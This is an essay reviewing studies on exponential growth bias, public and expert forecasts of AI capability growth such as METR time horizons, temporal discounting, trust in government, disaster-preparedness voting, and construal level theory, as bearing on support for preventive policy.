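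*Worry, Risk Perception, and Controllability Predict Intentions Toward COVID-19 Preventive Behaviors* (Sobkow, Zaleskiewicz and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment in Poland that found no effect of showing people how cases had grown. In late March 2020, the researchers randomly divided 253 students into five groups. One group saw a graph of cumulative cases in Poland, and another saw a graph that also included five other countries. Neither graph made students more willing to take precautions over the following months. With only about 50 students per group, the experiment could well have missed an effect as large as the German one. The students' willingness was also already high, averaging 5.9 out of 7, so it had little room to rise.

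Believing that a virus spreads faster may make people less cautious. *Fatalism, Beliefs, and Behaviors During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Akesson, Ashworth-Hayes and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 3,610 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. Participants saw either high or low expert estimates of how infectious the virus was. They had greatly overestimated its infectiousness, and the expert figures partly corrected them. The more infectious people believed the virus to be, the less willing they were to protect themselves, which Akesson and colleagues call the "fatalism effect". People who misjudge how quantities compound can still overestimate how infectious a particular virus is, so a campaign may be wrong to assume that they underrate the danger.

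### How a survey and an experiment can disagree

Suppose that understanding exponential growth raises support for restrictions by five percentage points. If the people who understand it also tend to be risk-takers, who would otherwise be five points less supportive than everyone else, a survey will find no difference in support between people who understand it and people who don't. Randomly assigning people to be taught about exponential growth avoids this problem.

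Gender could produce this kind of masking. In all four countries that Podkul and colleagues surveyed, women were less likely than men to choose "three weeks", although the gap in China was small. Yet women were generally at least as willing as men to take precautions. The researchers adjusted for gender, but they couldn't adjust for characteristics they hadn't measured.

They did adjust for fear, which creates a different problem. If understanding growth makes people more afraid, and fear makes them more cautious, comparing people with equal levels of fear removes that part of the effect. This probably isn't the main reason for the null results, because the unadjusted averages showed little pattern either.

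The two methods also measure different things. A puzzle about flu measures general skill, and someone who solves it may still think the outbreak in her own country is under control. In China, where cases rose by only about 0.1% during the survey, that belief would have been reasonable. Lammers and colleagues changed what people believed about a current outbreak minutes before asking them about distancing. The effect may be real but too short-lived to appear in a survey of what people normally think.

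### When better reasoning divides people

Teaching people to reason with numbers may not bring them closer politically. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), Dan Kahan and colleagues surveyed about 1,500 American adults. The people with the most scientific knowledge and the best numerical skills were the most divided over climate change, whereas they should have been the most concerned if public complacency came from a poor grasp of science. Among people who valued hierarchy and individual freedom, the more skilled were less concerned, while among people who valued equality and community, the more skilled were slightly more concerned.

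Kahan and colleagues explain this by what people gain or lose from holding a view. One voter's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but an opinion his friends and colleagues reject can lose him their trust. People who are good with numbers can use that skill to defend whatever their group already believes. But the study surveyed people without teaching them anything, so it can't show that teaching them would divide them further.

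The COVID-19 corrections raised support on average, even though conservatives and liberals already differed in how they saw the growth. Lammers and colleagues do not report whether the corrections worked equally well for both groups, so the average could reflect a large increase in one and none in the other. The virus had also been a political issue in the United States for only a few weeks, whereas Americans had argued over climate change for decades by 2012. If this timing made the difference, teaching people about growth would work best before parties take clear positions on the danger.

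### From a virus to a technology

All the corrections described here concerned COVID-19, and Lammers and colleagues suggest why they might work less well on other subjects. Earlier attempts to correct the bias had mostly failed, and the researchers think theirs succeeded because the virus threatened participants' own families and filled the news, which made people more willing to learn. AI ranks low among most people's concerns, so by this reasoning a short lesson about its growth might have little effect.

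The growth also has to continue at roughly the rate the lesson assumes. In the German experiment, the correct answer was 1.6 million cases by 9 April, but the United States had about 506,000 on 10 April. The case counts that Fansher and colleagues showed participants imply that cases doubled every three days in the week to 27 March, but took more than five days to double over the following eleven days. In Poland, Sobkow and colleagues found that cases rose almost linearly, by about 348 a day, in the month after their experiment began. A Polish student who assumed linear growth would have forecast that month fairly well. Anyone using exponential growth to argue for AI regulation therefore needs evidence that the growth will continue, as well as a good way to explain compounding.

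A forecast of more infections is a forecast of more harm, but more capable AI could bring better medicines as well as greater danger. Someone who learned that AI was improving faster than she had thought might therefore become more enthusiastic about it. The correction would raise her support for regulation only if she already believed that greater capability meant greater risk.

The speed of growth also matters. A quantity that doubles every three days grows 32-fold in 15 days, while one that doubles every year takes five years to grow as much. Slower growth leaves less error to correct over a short period, as Schonger and Sele found with the slower of their two outbreaks. The error can become just as large over a longer period, but voters then have to care about harm that is still years away.

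Finally, people need to see how the proposed measure would help. The German students became more favourable to contact restrictions, which obviously slow a virus, but their support for the other measures did not clearly increase. A law requiring safety tests before a company releases an AI model might not slow AI's growth, so even a voter who understood that growth could still wonder what the tests would achieve.

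## Whether the public underestimates the growth of AI

Trippenbach and colleagues claim that exponential growth bias makes warnings such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that people expect change to follow a straight line, so society and policymakers may underestimate how fast and disruptive AI will be. Neither paper tests the idea on AI or cites an experiment that does. An experiment could test it by correcting the bias in a random half of the participants and then asking all of them how realistic they find an AI scenario.

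The closest evidence comes from surveys that ask people when they expect AI to reach some level of ability. These surveys can show whether people expect too little progress, but not why they do.

### What a time horizon measures

Some of the most precise forecasts concern a measure called the time horizon, which comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times the successful attempts. An AI agent then tries each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which gives the agent's chance of success on tasks of any length:

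p = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the time a human expert needs for the task, and *b* is how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent has an even chance of success. The 80% horizon is always shorter. If *b* is 1, an agent with a 50% horizon of twelve hours has an 80% horizon of three hours.

The horizon describes how hard a task the agent can manage, not how long the agent works, which is usually much less time than a person would need. At its 50% horizon, an agent may consistently succeed on some tasks and consistently fail on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

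### Forecasts for an eight-hour task

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports forecasts of the growth of the 80% horizon, made in April and May 2026 by AI experts, members of the US public, and "superforecasters", who have strong records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The first two rows below give each group's median forecasts, and the last two extend its forecast for 2026 in two ways.

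| | Public | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3 hours | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours |
| Year in which it reaches 8 hours | 2037 | 2030 | 2028 |
| Year, if it gains the same number of hours each month | 2029 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Year, if it keeps doubling at the same intervals | 2027 | 2027 | 2027 |

The public expected almost as much progress by the end of 2026 as the experts did, but expected it to slow sharply after that. Their forecast rose from three hours to eight by 2037, or about half an hour a year, after a gain of 1.5 hours in just over eight months.

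Exponential growth bias can't explain such a late date on its own. Someone with the most extreme form of the bias, who treats all growth as linear, would still predict eight hours in 2029. Even the experts' date is later than their own linear projection. The comparison is rough because each median comes from a separate question, and no one person necessarily gave both answers, but eight years is a large gap to attribute to that.

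All three groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's forecast for the end of the year. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam later used a broader index of AI ability to estimate that METR's 80% horizon would be 26.7 hours on 1 September. That figure is converted from the index rather than measured directly, but even if it were three times too high, AI would have passed the eight-hour mark in 2026. The superforecasters' date for that mark would then be two years late, and the public's would be eleven years late.

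The public also raised its expectations less than experts and superforecasters did as AI improved. The Forecasting Research Institute had panellists rate how much AI would affect society by 2040 on a ten-level scale, in mid-2025 and nine months later. The average rating rose by 0.39 levels among superforecasters, 0.20 among experts and 0.07 among the public.

### Early dates for vaguer milestones

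Other surveys give the opposite impression. In 2023, the Sentience Institute asked US adults when three kinds of AI would be created. The median answers were two years for artificial general intelligence (AGI) and five each for human-level AI and superintelligence. The survey did not define any of these terms.

Americans have predicted early dates for advanced AI even when given a definition of it. Zhang and Dafoe's 2018 survey defined "high-level machine intelligence" for respondents as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. The median respondent gave this a 54% chance by 2028, according to GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*. When the researchers combined the forecasts using a method applied earlier to AI experts, the public's forecast reached a 50% chance in 2026 and the experts' in 2061, though the experts had read a stricter definition.

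Swedes were much more sceptical. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) surveyed 1,026 adults between June and October 2024. About 72% thought AI would never do all types of jobs as well as humans, and only 13% expected it to do so within ten years. Two-thirds thought superintelligent machines beyond human control would never arrive.

Some of the difference probably comes from the questions. "All types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, which "almost all economically relevant tasks" may not bring to mind. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a survey in which a similar change in wording moved AI researchers' forecasts by 69 years. The researchers gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at all tasks by 2047, but of fully automating all occupations only by 2116. The Swedish respondents also had to choose between "will" and "will not". Someone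 who put the chance at 40% would reasonably choose "will not" and be counted as expecting it never to happen, whereas Zhang and Dafoe would have recorded the 40%.

These surveys questioned different people in different years, but one person could easily give both an early date and a late one. For example, a retired nurse who first tried ChatGPT in 2023 might have seen it write poems and discuss her medication, and guessed that "general intelligence" was about two years away. If asked when AI will reliably complete programming tasks that take an expert a full day, she might remember the chatbot's mistakes and, knowing nothing about programming, guess a decade or more. Her answers would contradict each other if she meant by AGI what researchers usually mean, because such a system could do a day's programming, but nobody gave her that definition. It is therefore hard to conclude from her early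 date that she understands how fast AI is growing, or from her late one that she is complacent about it.

### Bias, ignorance and doubt

People can underestimate AI's growth for several reasons. The 80% horizon was 1.5 hours in April 2026. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach eight hours in September 2027.

- A teacher knows the doubling time but adds 1.5 hours every seven months instead of doubling. She arrives at October 2028.
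- An engineer compounds correctly but assumes that AI doubles every two years, as the number of transistors on a chip has roughly done. He arrives at early 2031.
- An investor knows the doubling time and compounds correctly, but expects progress to stall at four hours until someone invents a new method. She says 2037.

The teacher is the only one of the three with exponential growth bias, and the only one a lesson on compounding would help. The engineer assumes the wrong growth rate, and the investor doubts that the trend will last, which may not be an error.

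The bias shifts the teacher's estimate by only about 13 months, because going from 1.5 hours to eight takes 2.4 doublings. The eight-hour question is therefore a weak test of the bias. *AI 2027* depends on many more doublings, so the bias could do more to make a reader sceptical of it.

Specialists who understand compounding have still guessed too low because the growth rate rose. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025. A 210-day doubling time means growth of about 3.3 times in a year, and a 135-day one means about 6.5 times. After two years of growth at the 135-day rate, a forecast based on the 210-day rate would be too low by a factor of almost four.

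Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, seems to have underestimated AI's growth in a January 2026 forecast. The best 50% horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for a recent speed-up and guessed 24 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that by early March a newer model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and the forecast already seemed much too conservative. That estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

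The speed of AI progress also surprised the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called this "very unexpected" and brought their forecasts for automated AI research forward to 2027. Their surprise probably didn't come from a failure to grasp exponential growth.

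Doubt about whether the trend will last is harder to judge. Exponential growth in the real world usually stops at some point, as it did in COVID-19 outbreaks, and a curve that later levels off looks exponential at first. METR has seen no sign of a slowdown in time horizons, but notes that the early part of such a curve can't reliably show where the ceiling is. The data so far therefore can't settle whether an investor who expects a stall is right.

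Researchers could separate the three explanations with a survey experiment. One group would forecast AI progress without any information, a second would be told the current horizon and doubling time, and a third would also be told to assume that the doubling time stays constant. If the second group's forecasts were higher than the first's, people had not known the rate. If the third group's were higher still, that would suggest people doubted the trend would continue. Any error left in the third group's forecasts would be due to exponential growth bias.

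### Exponential abilities and slower effects

There is strong evidence that AI's abilities are growing exponentially on tasks a computer can check. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the time horizons of models released between 2019 and March 2025 much better than a straight line, and later found similar trends outside software, although the horizons differed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a pseudonymous reanalysis (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time would stay the same if the error scaled every horizon equally.

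METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that needs judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful.

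Doubling the length of the tasks AI can do is not the same as doubling its capability, because equal multiples of task length are not equally hard to achieve. O'Neill and colleagues treat the two as equivalent when they calculate that AI will be over 1,000 times as capable within six years. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

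Horizons also seem far shorter in ordinary work. Naam compares the estimate of 26.7 hours with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally, which imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes and 9 minutes, and argues that OpenAI's grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predict. The comparison has problems, some of which Naam discusses. Some workplace requests may be impossible, and if a fifth of them were, even a perfect system could do no better than 80%. Still, Epoch AI, a research group, found something similar when it gave six models real tasks from its own staff's work. None met its standard for an employee, including the two that lead its index of AI ability, reports Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

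Steady gains in ability can also produce uneven gains in usefulness. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all go right, and failures are independent. At 80% reliability per step, AI completes the whole job 11% of the time, so a person has to check everything. At 98%, it succeeds 82% of the time. An employer might see little benefit for years and then a great deal within months.

Economists disagree about how much AI will change the economy. The forecasts that O'Neill and colleagues review range from a few per cent of extra output over a decade to explosive growth. The review attributes most of the difference to whether the forecaster expects AGI. The lower estimates also assume that businesses adopt AI slowly and that people's demand for what it produces runs out. A voter who expects gradual social change may therefore agree with many economists rather than misunderstand exponential growth.

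Expecting slower progress also doesn't seem to make people relaxed about AI. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, 42% of the public thought AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 57.5% of experts and about 70% of superforecasters. The groups differ in many other ways, so this doesn't show that slower forecasts cause pessimism. But the group that most underestimated AI's progress was also the least optimistic about its effects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people are calm about AI because they can't see how fast it is growing.

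## Why voters give less weight to future harm

A voter can forecast a danger correctly and still give it little weight because it is decades away. Discounting means giving a future benefit or harm less weight than the same one today. At a discount rate of 3% a year, a harm of 100 in 30 years counts the same as a harm of 41 today. Discounting differs from psychological distance, which is the feeling that a danger is remote.

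### Three forms of discounting

The table gives the three most common formulas for the value today of an amount *A* that arrives after *D* years. The discount rates *r* and *k* are positive, and β and δ are between 0 and 1.

| Form | Value today | What it predicts about postponing action |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *A* ÷ (1 + *r*)ᴰ | People keep to their plans. If they are willing to pay a cost in ten years, they will still be willing when the time comes. |
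| Hyperbolic | *A* ÷ (1 + *kD*) | People approve of a measure while it is years away and turn against it as the cost approaches. |
| Present-biased (β–δ) | *A* if it arrives now, βδᴰ*A* if it arrives later | People want to act soon, but never today. |

*Temporal Discounting of Losses* treats the exponential form as the rational standard, but reports that the hyperbolic form usually fits people's actual choices better.

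Present bias can postpone a worthwhile measure forever. Suppose a flood barrier costs 10 in the year a town builds it and prevents damage of 13 a year later. A resident who discounts exponentially at 3% values the benefit at 12.6 and wants to build now. Her neighbour is present-biased, with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.97. He values the same benefit at 8.8, less than the cost, so he votes against building this year. He favours building next year, because both the cost and the benefit are then in the future, and he values them today at 6.8 and 8.6. But when next year comes, the cost is immediate again and he votes to wait.

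### Discounting and misread growth

Discounting and exponential growth bias can both make a voter indifferent to a distant danger, but one effect can be much larger than the other. For example, a harm of size 1 might grow by 20% a year while a voter discounts future harm at 3% a year.

| | Harm after 30 years | Value today |
|---|---|---|
| Growth read correctly | 237 | 98 |
| Growth read as a straight line | 7 | 3 |

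Reading the growth as a straight line makes the harm look 34 times smaller, while discounting makes it count 2.4 times less. The discount rate would have to be about 12.5% a year to have as large an effect as the misreading. When growth is slower, discounting can matter more than the misreading. A harm growing by 5% a year reaches 4.3 times its starting size after 30 years. Someone who expects a straight line predicts 2.5 times, which is too low by a factor of 1.7.

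Discounting at 3% does not justify ignoring the faster-growing danger, because the harm grows faster than the discount rate. Its present value rises from about 5 for the harm in year 10 to 98 for the harm in year 30. A voter who still thinks the danger is too distant to matter has probably misjudged its growth, discounts very steeply, or doubts the forecast or the proposed remedy.

### Impatience or doubt

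Voters may resist long-term policies because they are impatient, as political scientists long assumed, but they may also overlook distant effects or doubt that the promised benefits will ever arrive. That doubt can look like impatience. If a policy has a 2% chance of being abandoned each year, it has a 90% chance of surviving five years and a 45% chance of surviving 40. A perfectly patient voter would then value a benefit due in 40 years about half as much as the same benefit due in five. *Measuring Time Preferences in Large Surveys* notes that standard measures of patience tend to mix up people's attitudes to delay and to risk.

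Jacobs and Matthews (2012), in *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, tried to separate these explanations with a survey experiment on Americans, run in two waves in 2008. Participants read a short brief explaining that Social Security, the US public pension programme, would run short of money, forcing large tax rises and benefit cuts. A reform would raise taxes and trim benefits slightly now, and save the money to avoid the larger sacrifice later. Participants were randomly assigned a version of the brief that put the shortfall 5, 10 or 40 years away.

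*Does Timing Matter?*, an early draft by Jacobs and Matthews (2008), gives results for the 1,067 people in the first wave. On a scale from 0 to 1, support for the reform was 0.10 higher when the benefits were five years away than when they were 40 years away. That is about a third of a standard deviation, similar to the difference associated with having a college degree. The experiment may understate the effect of a 40-year delay, because half of those who read "40 years" expected trouble within 20. But timing was not the main obstacle to the reform, which 59% of the sample opposed.

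The delay mattered even though the benefits stayed on the screen while people answered. Participants also did not behave as discounting formulas predict. In some versions of the brief, later benefits were larger to compensate for the wait. Anyone applying a discount rate should have found a long delay more acceptable in those versions, but the larger benefits made no detectable difference.

Trust in government mattered more. Jacobs and Matthews asked participants whether people in government waste a lot of tax money. Among those who thought so, willingness to pay for the reform was 18 points lower on a 100-point scale when the benefits were 40 years away instead of five. The delay had no detectable effect among the other participants. In the published article, Jacobs and Matthews conclude that voters favour the present largely because they are uncertain about the future, and find little evidence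 of impatience.

The finding about trust is less secure than the finding about timing. In the first wave, it appeared for only one of three trust questions, and it was clear only when participants said whether they would be willing to pay. The 18-point gap comes from the participants who read nothing about the reform's chances of success. Jacobs and Matthews also couldn't randomly assign people to trust the government, so something else about distrustful people might explain their answers. They did rule out one possibility, that trusting people had read the brief less carefully and missed the date.

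In a more direct test, researchers told a random group that experts thought the reform would work. In the first wave, this barely raised people's confidence and did not significantly reduce the effect of timing. But Jacobs and Matthews (2013), in *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier*, report that describing the reform as "easy to carry out" and a matter of bookkeeping did reduce the effect significantly. Experiments elsewhere give less support to the trust explanation. In Finland, trust did not change how much a policy's time horizon mattered to people, and a German experiment on climate policy found little sign that trust altered which policies people preferred, even when the policies were costly and uncertain.

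Voters might also discount later benefits because they expect to be dead by then. Barnfield (2024), in *Policy discounting across and beyond the lifespan*, tested this on 2,405 people in the United Kingdom. Participants repeatedly chose between two hypothetical policies that would save lives. The cost, the number of lives saved, the policy area and the delay all varied at random. Participants were 8 percentage points less likely to choose a policy if its benefits came shortly after their own lifetime instead of within it, and 14 points less likely if they came long after. Support fell fairly steadily as the delay grew, with no extra drop at death.

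In Barnfield's study, the number of lives saved mattered considerably more than the delay, and participants preferred a large benefit later to a small one sooner. This conflicts with the idea that voters don't care about the future. But the policies cost between £10 million and £500 million of public money, and participants didn't have to imagine paying higher taxes. In the Social Security experiment, timing mattered most when the question drew attention to the personal cost.

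### Trust and future generations

If doubt is the main obstacle, people who care about future generations may still oppose policies meant to help them. *Governing for Future Generations* (Fairbrother, Arrhenius and colleagues, 2021) surveyed about 4,700 people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China. Respondents were asked how much they thought and cared about people not yet born, and how much they trusted their parliament. Each then rated one policy that would cost people now and benefit people later by reducing either global warming or the national debt.

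Most respondents in every country said they cared about future people at least moderately. Those who cared more were more supportive of the policies, but trust in parliament predicted support more strongly than concern did. The pattern held for both global warming and debt, so it did not depend on people's views about climate science. Much of the link between trust and support disappeared once the researchers accounted for how confident people were that the policy would help. This fits the idea that trust increases support by making people more likely to believe that a policy will deliver what it promises.

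Economists often justify discounting by arguing that future people will be richer, so today's poorer generation should sacrifice less for them. If voters reasoned this way, those who expected living standards to rise would be less willing to make sacrifices. Fairbrother and colleagues found that these voters were more willing. Perhaps such voters had more faith in their institutions in general, which would make both progress and successful policies seem more likely.

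These results are correlations, and some people's tendency to give high ratings on 0-to-10 scales would produce some of the same pattern. The study also included an experiment in which some respondents rated how much future people would gain if warming or debt actually fell, and others rated the gain if the government announced policies to reduce it. In every country except China, people expected smaller gains from the announcement. So they doubted that governments would follow through, though the experiment does not show how much this doubt reduced their support.

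Later surveys suggest that distrust also affects how people see the costs. Uppsala University's *Trust more important than cost in climate policy* (2025) reports that, in a survey of over 6,000 people in four European countries, those with little political trust were more likely to overestimate the cost of climate policies and were especially resistant to taxes. Doubts about competence seem to matter more than doubts about honesty. *Political trust and public support for climate policy in Europe* found that people who thought politicians were competent were more likely to support climate policy, but there was no such link with beliefs about corruption. In the Social Security experiment, too, it mattered whether people thought government wasted money, but not whether they thought officials were crooked.

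### Relief and preparedness at elections

Voters' behaviour at elections is less encouraging than their survey answers. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) compared federal disaster spending in US counties with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They looked at changes within each county, which controls for lasting differences between places such as a hurricane-prone coast and an inland city.

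Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's share of a county's vote by about 0.8 percentage points. Spending on preparedness, such as flood defences and emergency training, had no detectable effect on votes. Between 1985 and 2004 the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

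Yet preparedness seems to have been an excellent investment. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two election cycles, about $6.7 million, reduced damage in the next cycle by about $49.4 million, or $7.37 for each dollar spent. The total rises to about $15 per dollar when it includes damage prevented in later years, adjusted for interest and for flood defences wearing out.

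These figures are uncertain. The standard error of the underlying estimate implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the $7.37 figure, though even at the bottom of that range, preparedness would have paid for itself within one election cycle. The figures are also averages, and Healy and Malhotra point out that if governments fund the most urgent projects first, the next dollar will prevent less damage than the average dollar.

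Despite the article's title, its evidence does not show that voters discount the future heavily. Spending just before an election had a similar effect on votes to spending two or three years earlier, whereas short-sighted voters should have rewarded the recent spending more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to individuals, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but relief that helped a whole community, such as clearing debris, won no detectable votes. People may therefore have rewarded money they personally received, whenever it came. Healy and Malhotra could not properly test whether voters would reward preparedness grants to individuals, because only 0.4% of preparedness spending took that form.

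Election results also can't show whether voters dislike preparedness or don't know about it. Recent surveys suggest that many like it. Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026) reports that Americans allotted 48% to preparedness, a far larger share than the country spends on it. Majorities favoured prevention regardless of party or trust in the government. Trust may matter less when people are deciding how to divide money than when a politician asks them for more.

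Legislators may misread their voters as well. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* reports that legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes research that traced opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information rather than a lack of experience with disasters. A voter could want the government to build levees, never learn that it had built one, and vote for the president who sent her a cheque after the flood. Voters could therefore support preparedness in surveys and still reward relief in elections.

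### When success is a disaster that never happens

If voters oppose a preventive policy because they are impatient, governments can make it more popular by delaying its costs. A present-biased voter may accept a cost in ten years that he would reject today. Jacobs and Matthews note that Margaret Thatcher and Ronald Reagan did something similar with pension cuts, scheduling the deepest ones to begin more than a decade after the laws passed. But delay is a poor answer to an exponential risk if it also postpones the protection, because a harm growing by 20% a year becomes about six times as large in ten years.

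Delaying a policy's costs does little to reassure voters who doubt that the policy will work or last. They need some reason to believe that it will. In follow-up studies, Jacobs and Matthews found that Americans were more willing to pay higher taxes for education and the environment when the money would go into a fund legally reserved for that purpose. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure if their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project.

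Even when a policy reduces the risk of a rare disaster, voters see almost no evidence that it is working. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening each year, and a new safety rule would cut this to 1% if it works. The chance of ten years without a disaster is 90% if the rule works and 82% if it does nothing. A voter who began by thinking the rule had an even chance of working should raise that to only about 53% after ten quiet years, and she will have paid for the rule in every one of them. A government will therefore find it much harder to build trust through its record on rare disasters than on yearly floods, where people can see the barrier stop the water.

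If voters reward only what they notice or receive, they may reward prevention only when they can see it. Healy and Malhotra contrast most disaster preparedness with airport security, which every passenger sees and in which the US government invested heavily after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also examined Project Impact, a late-1990s programme that gave selected communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters and involved local businesses and leaders in the work. Between the 1996 and 2000 elections, the change in the vote for the Democrats, who held the presidency, was 1.9 points more favourable in participating counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this result only suggestive, since the counties may have differed in other ways. It is also unclear whether voters were rewarding the safety or the grant.

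## Whether making a danger feel near raises support

Psychological distance, the feeling that a danger is remote, has four dimensions: time, place, likelihood and the kind of people affected. A flood may feel remote because it is thirty years away, will hit another country, will probably never happen, or will harm people unlike oneself. Campaigners hope this feeling is easier to change than a discount rate, so they describe heatwaves in the reader's city instead of polar bears on melting ice. By the same reasoning, campaigners would tell people that advanced AI may be two years away, if forecasts support that.

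Psychological distance and risk perception both include how likely people think a harm is. Someone who doubts that climate change will happen counts as psychologically distant from it and will usually be unconcerned too. A survey that finds a link between distance and concern may therefore have partly measured the same belief twice.

A danger can also be near in one respect and remote in another. Many Swedes in Fors Connolly and colleagues' survey thought uncontrollable superintelligent machines would never arrive. A story about what such machines might do to Stockholm would set the danger in their own country, but it would not address their doubt that the machines will ever exist.

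### Construal level theory

The usual justification for making a danger feel near comes from construal level theory, which the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman developed. According to the theory, people think abstractly about things that feel distant and concretely about things that feel close. A guest invited to a wedding next year will think of a couple celebrating their love, but the day before the wedding she will think about what to wear and how to get there.

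*Climate Change From a Distance* applies the theory to the public's lack of engagement with climate change. According to *Values interact with psychological distance and eco-anxiety to promote climate engagement*, the expected benefit of making a danger feel close is that people think about it more concretely, which makes them more likely to engage.

The second of those steps doesn't clearly follow from the theory. People thinking abstractly about an action focus on its purpose, while people thinking concretely focus on how to carry it out. A voter might see a carbon tax that starts in ten years as a way to protect the climate, but see one that starts next month as a higher heating bill. The voter might therefore like the tax better when it is years away, and a campaigner who makes the danger feel close may also make the cost of dealing with it feel close.

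Recent replications cast doubt on the first step. In Liberman and Trope's original 1998 experiment, 32 people imagined everyday activities, such as locking a door, and chose either a concrete description of each ("putting a key in the lock") or an abstract one ("securing the house"). Those who imagined doing these things next year chose the abstract description more often than those who imagined doing them tomorrow, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations.

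In *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2026) repeated this experiment and a similar one about place, and built new versions for social closeness and likelihood. In all, 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions tested 11,775 people. The table gives the results in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Distance | Near version | Distant version | Increase in felt distance | Increase in abstract thinking | Original result |
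|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow | Next year | 0.98 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.92 |
| Place | New home near one's own city | New home near a faraway city | 1.22 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.55 |
| Social closeness | A similar person | A dissimilar person | 1.58 | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | None |
| Likelihood | 95% chance | 5% chance | 1.98 | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | None |

The distant versions felt much more distant, but people thought about them only slightly more abstractly. In the time experiment, participants chose an average of 9.4 abstract descriptions out of 19 for next year and 9.1 for tomorrow. A study would need about 4,900 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect this small, and the median earlier experiment had 70.

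A flaw in the questionnaire reversed the expected result for social closeness. The abstract descriptions generally sounded more flattering, and participants preferred flattering descriptions of people like themselves. The effect disappeared once the researchers adjusted for this.

The experiments used only one measure of abstract thinking, but it was sensitive. People's answers differed by 1.42 standard deviations when researchers simply asked them to think abstractly or concretely. The participants were mostly young (average age 21.6), and they imagined brushing their teeth or painting a room, either tomorrow or next year. People might think differently about a catastrophe decades away.

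Other replications have gone badly too. *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), presented at a meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science, repeated 20 randomly chosen published studies with larger samples, 6,513 people in total. Nineteen failed to replicate. In *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation*, McCarthy, Hartnett and colleagues used several laboratories to retest McCarthy's earlier finding that whether someone is "warm" or "cold" matters more to people's impressions when the information feels distant. Calderon and colleagues list the retest among those that found no significant effect or the opposite one.

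Making a danger feel near could still raise support for policy in some other way, for instance by frightening people or persuading them that it concerns their families. The replications by Calderon and colleagues didn't measure attitudes or behaviour, so the evidence on support has to come from experiments that measured it.

### Local climate messages

Climate researchers have studied this question longest. *Climate Change From a Distance* reviews surveys, several of which found that people who see climate change as more distant are less concerned about it. But concern could also make climate change feel nearer. Someone who worries about the climate may read about it and so connect last summer's drought to it, which a sceptic might not do.

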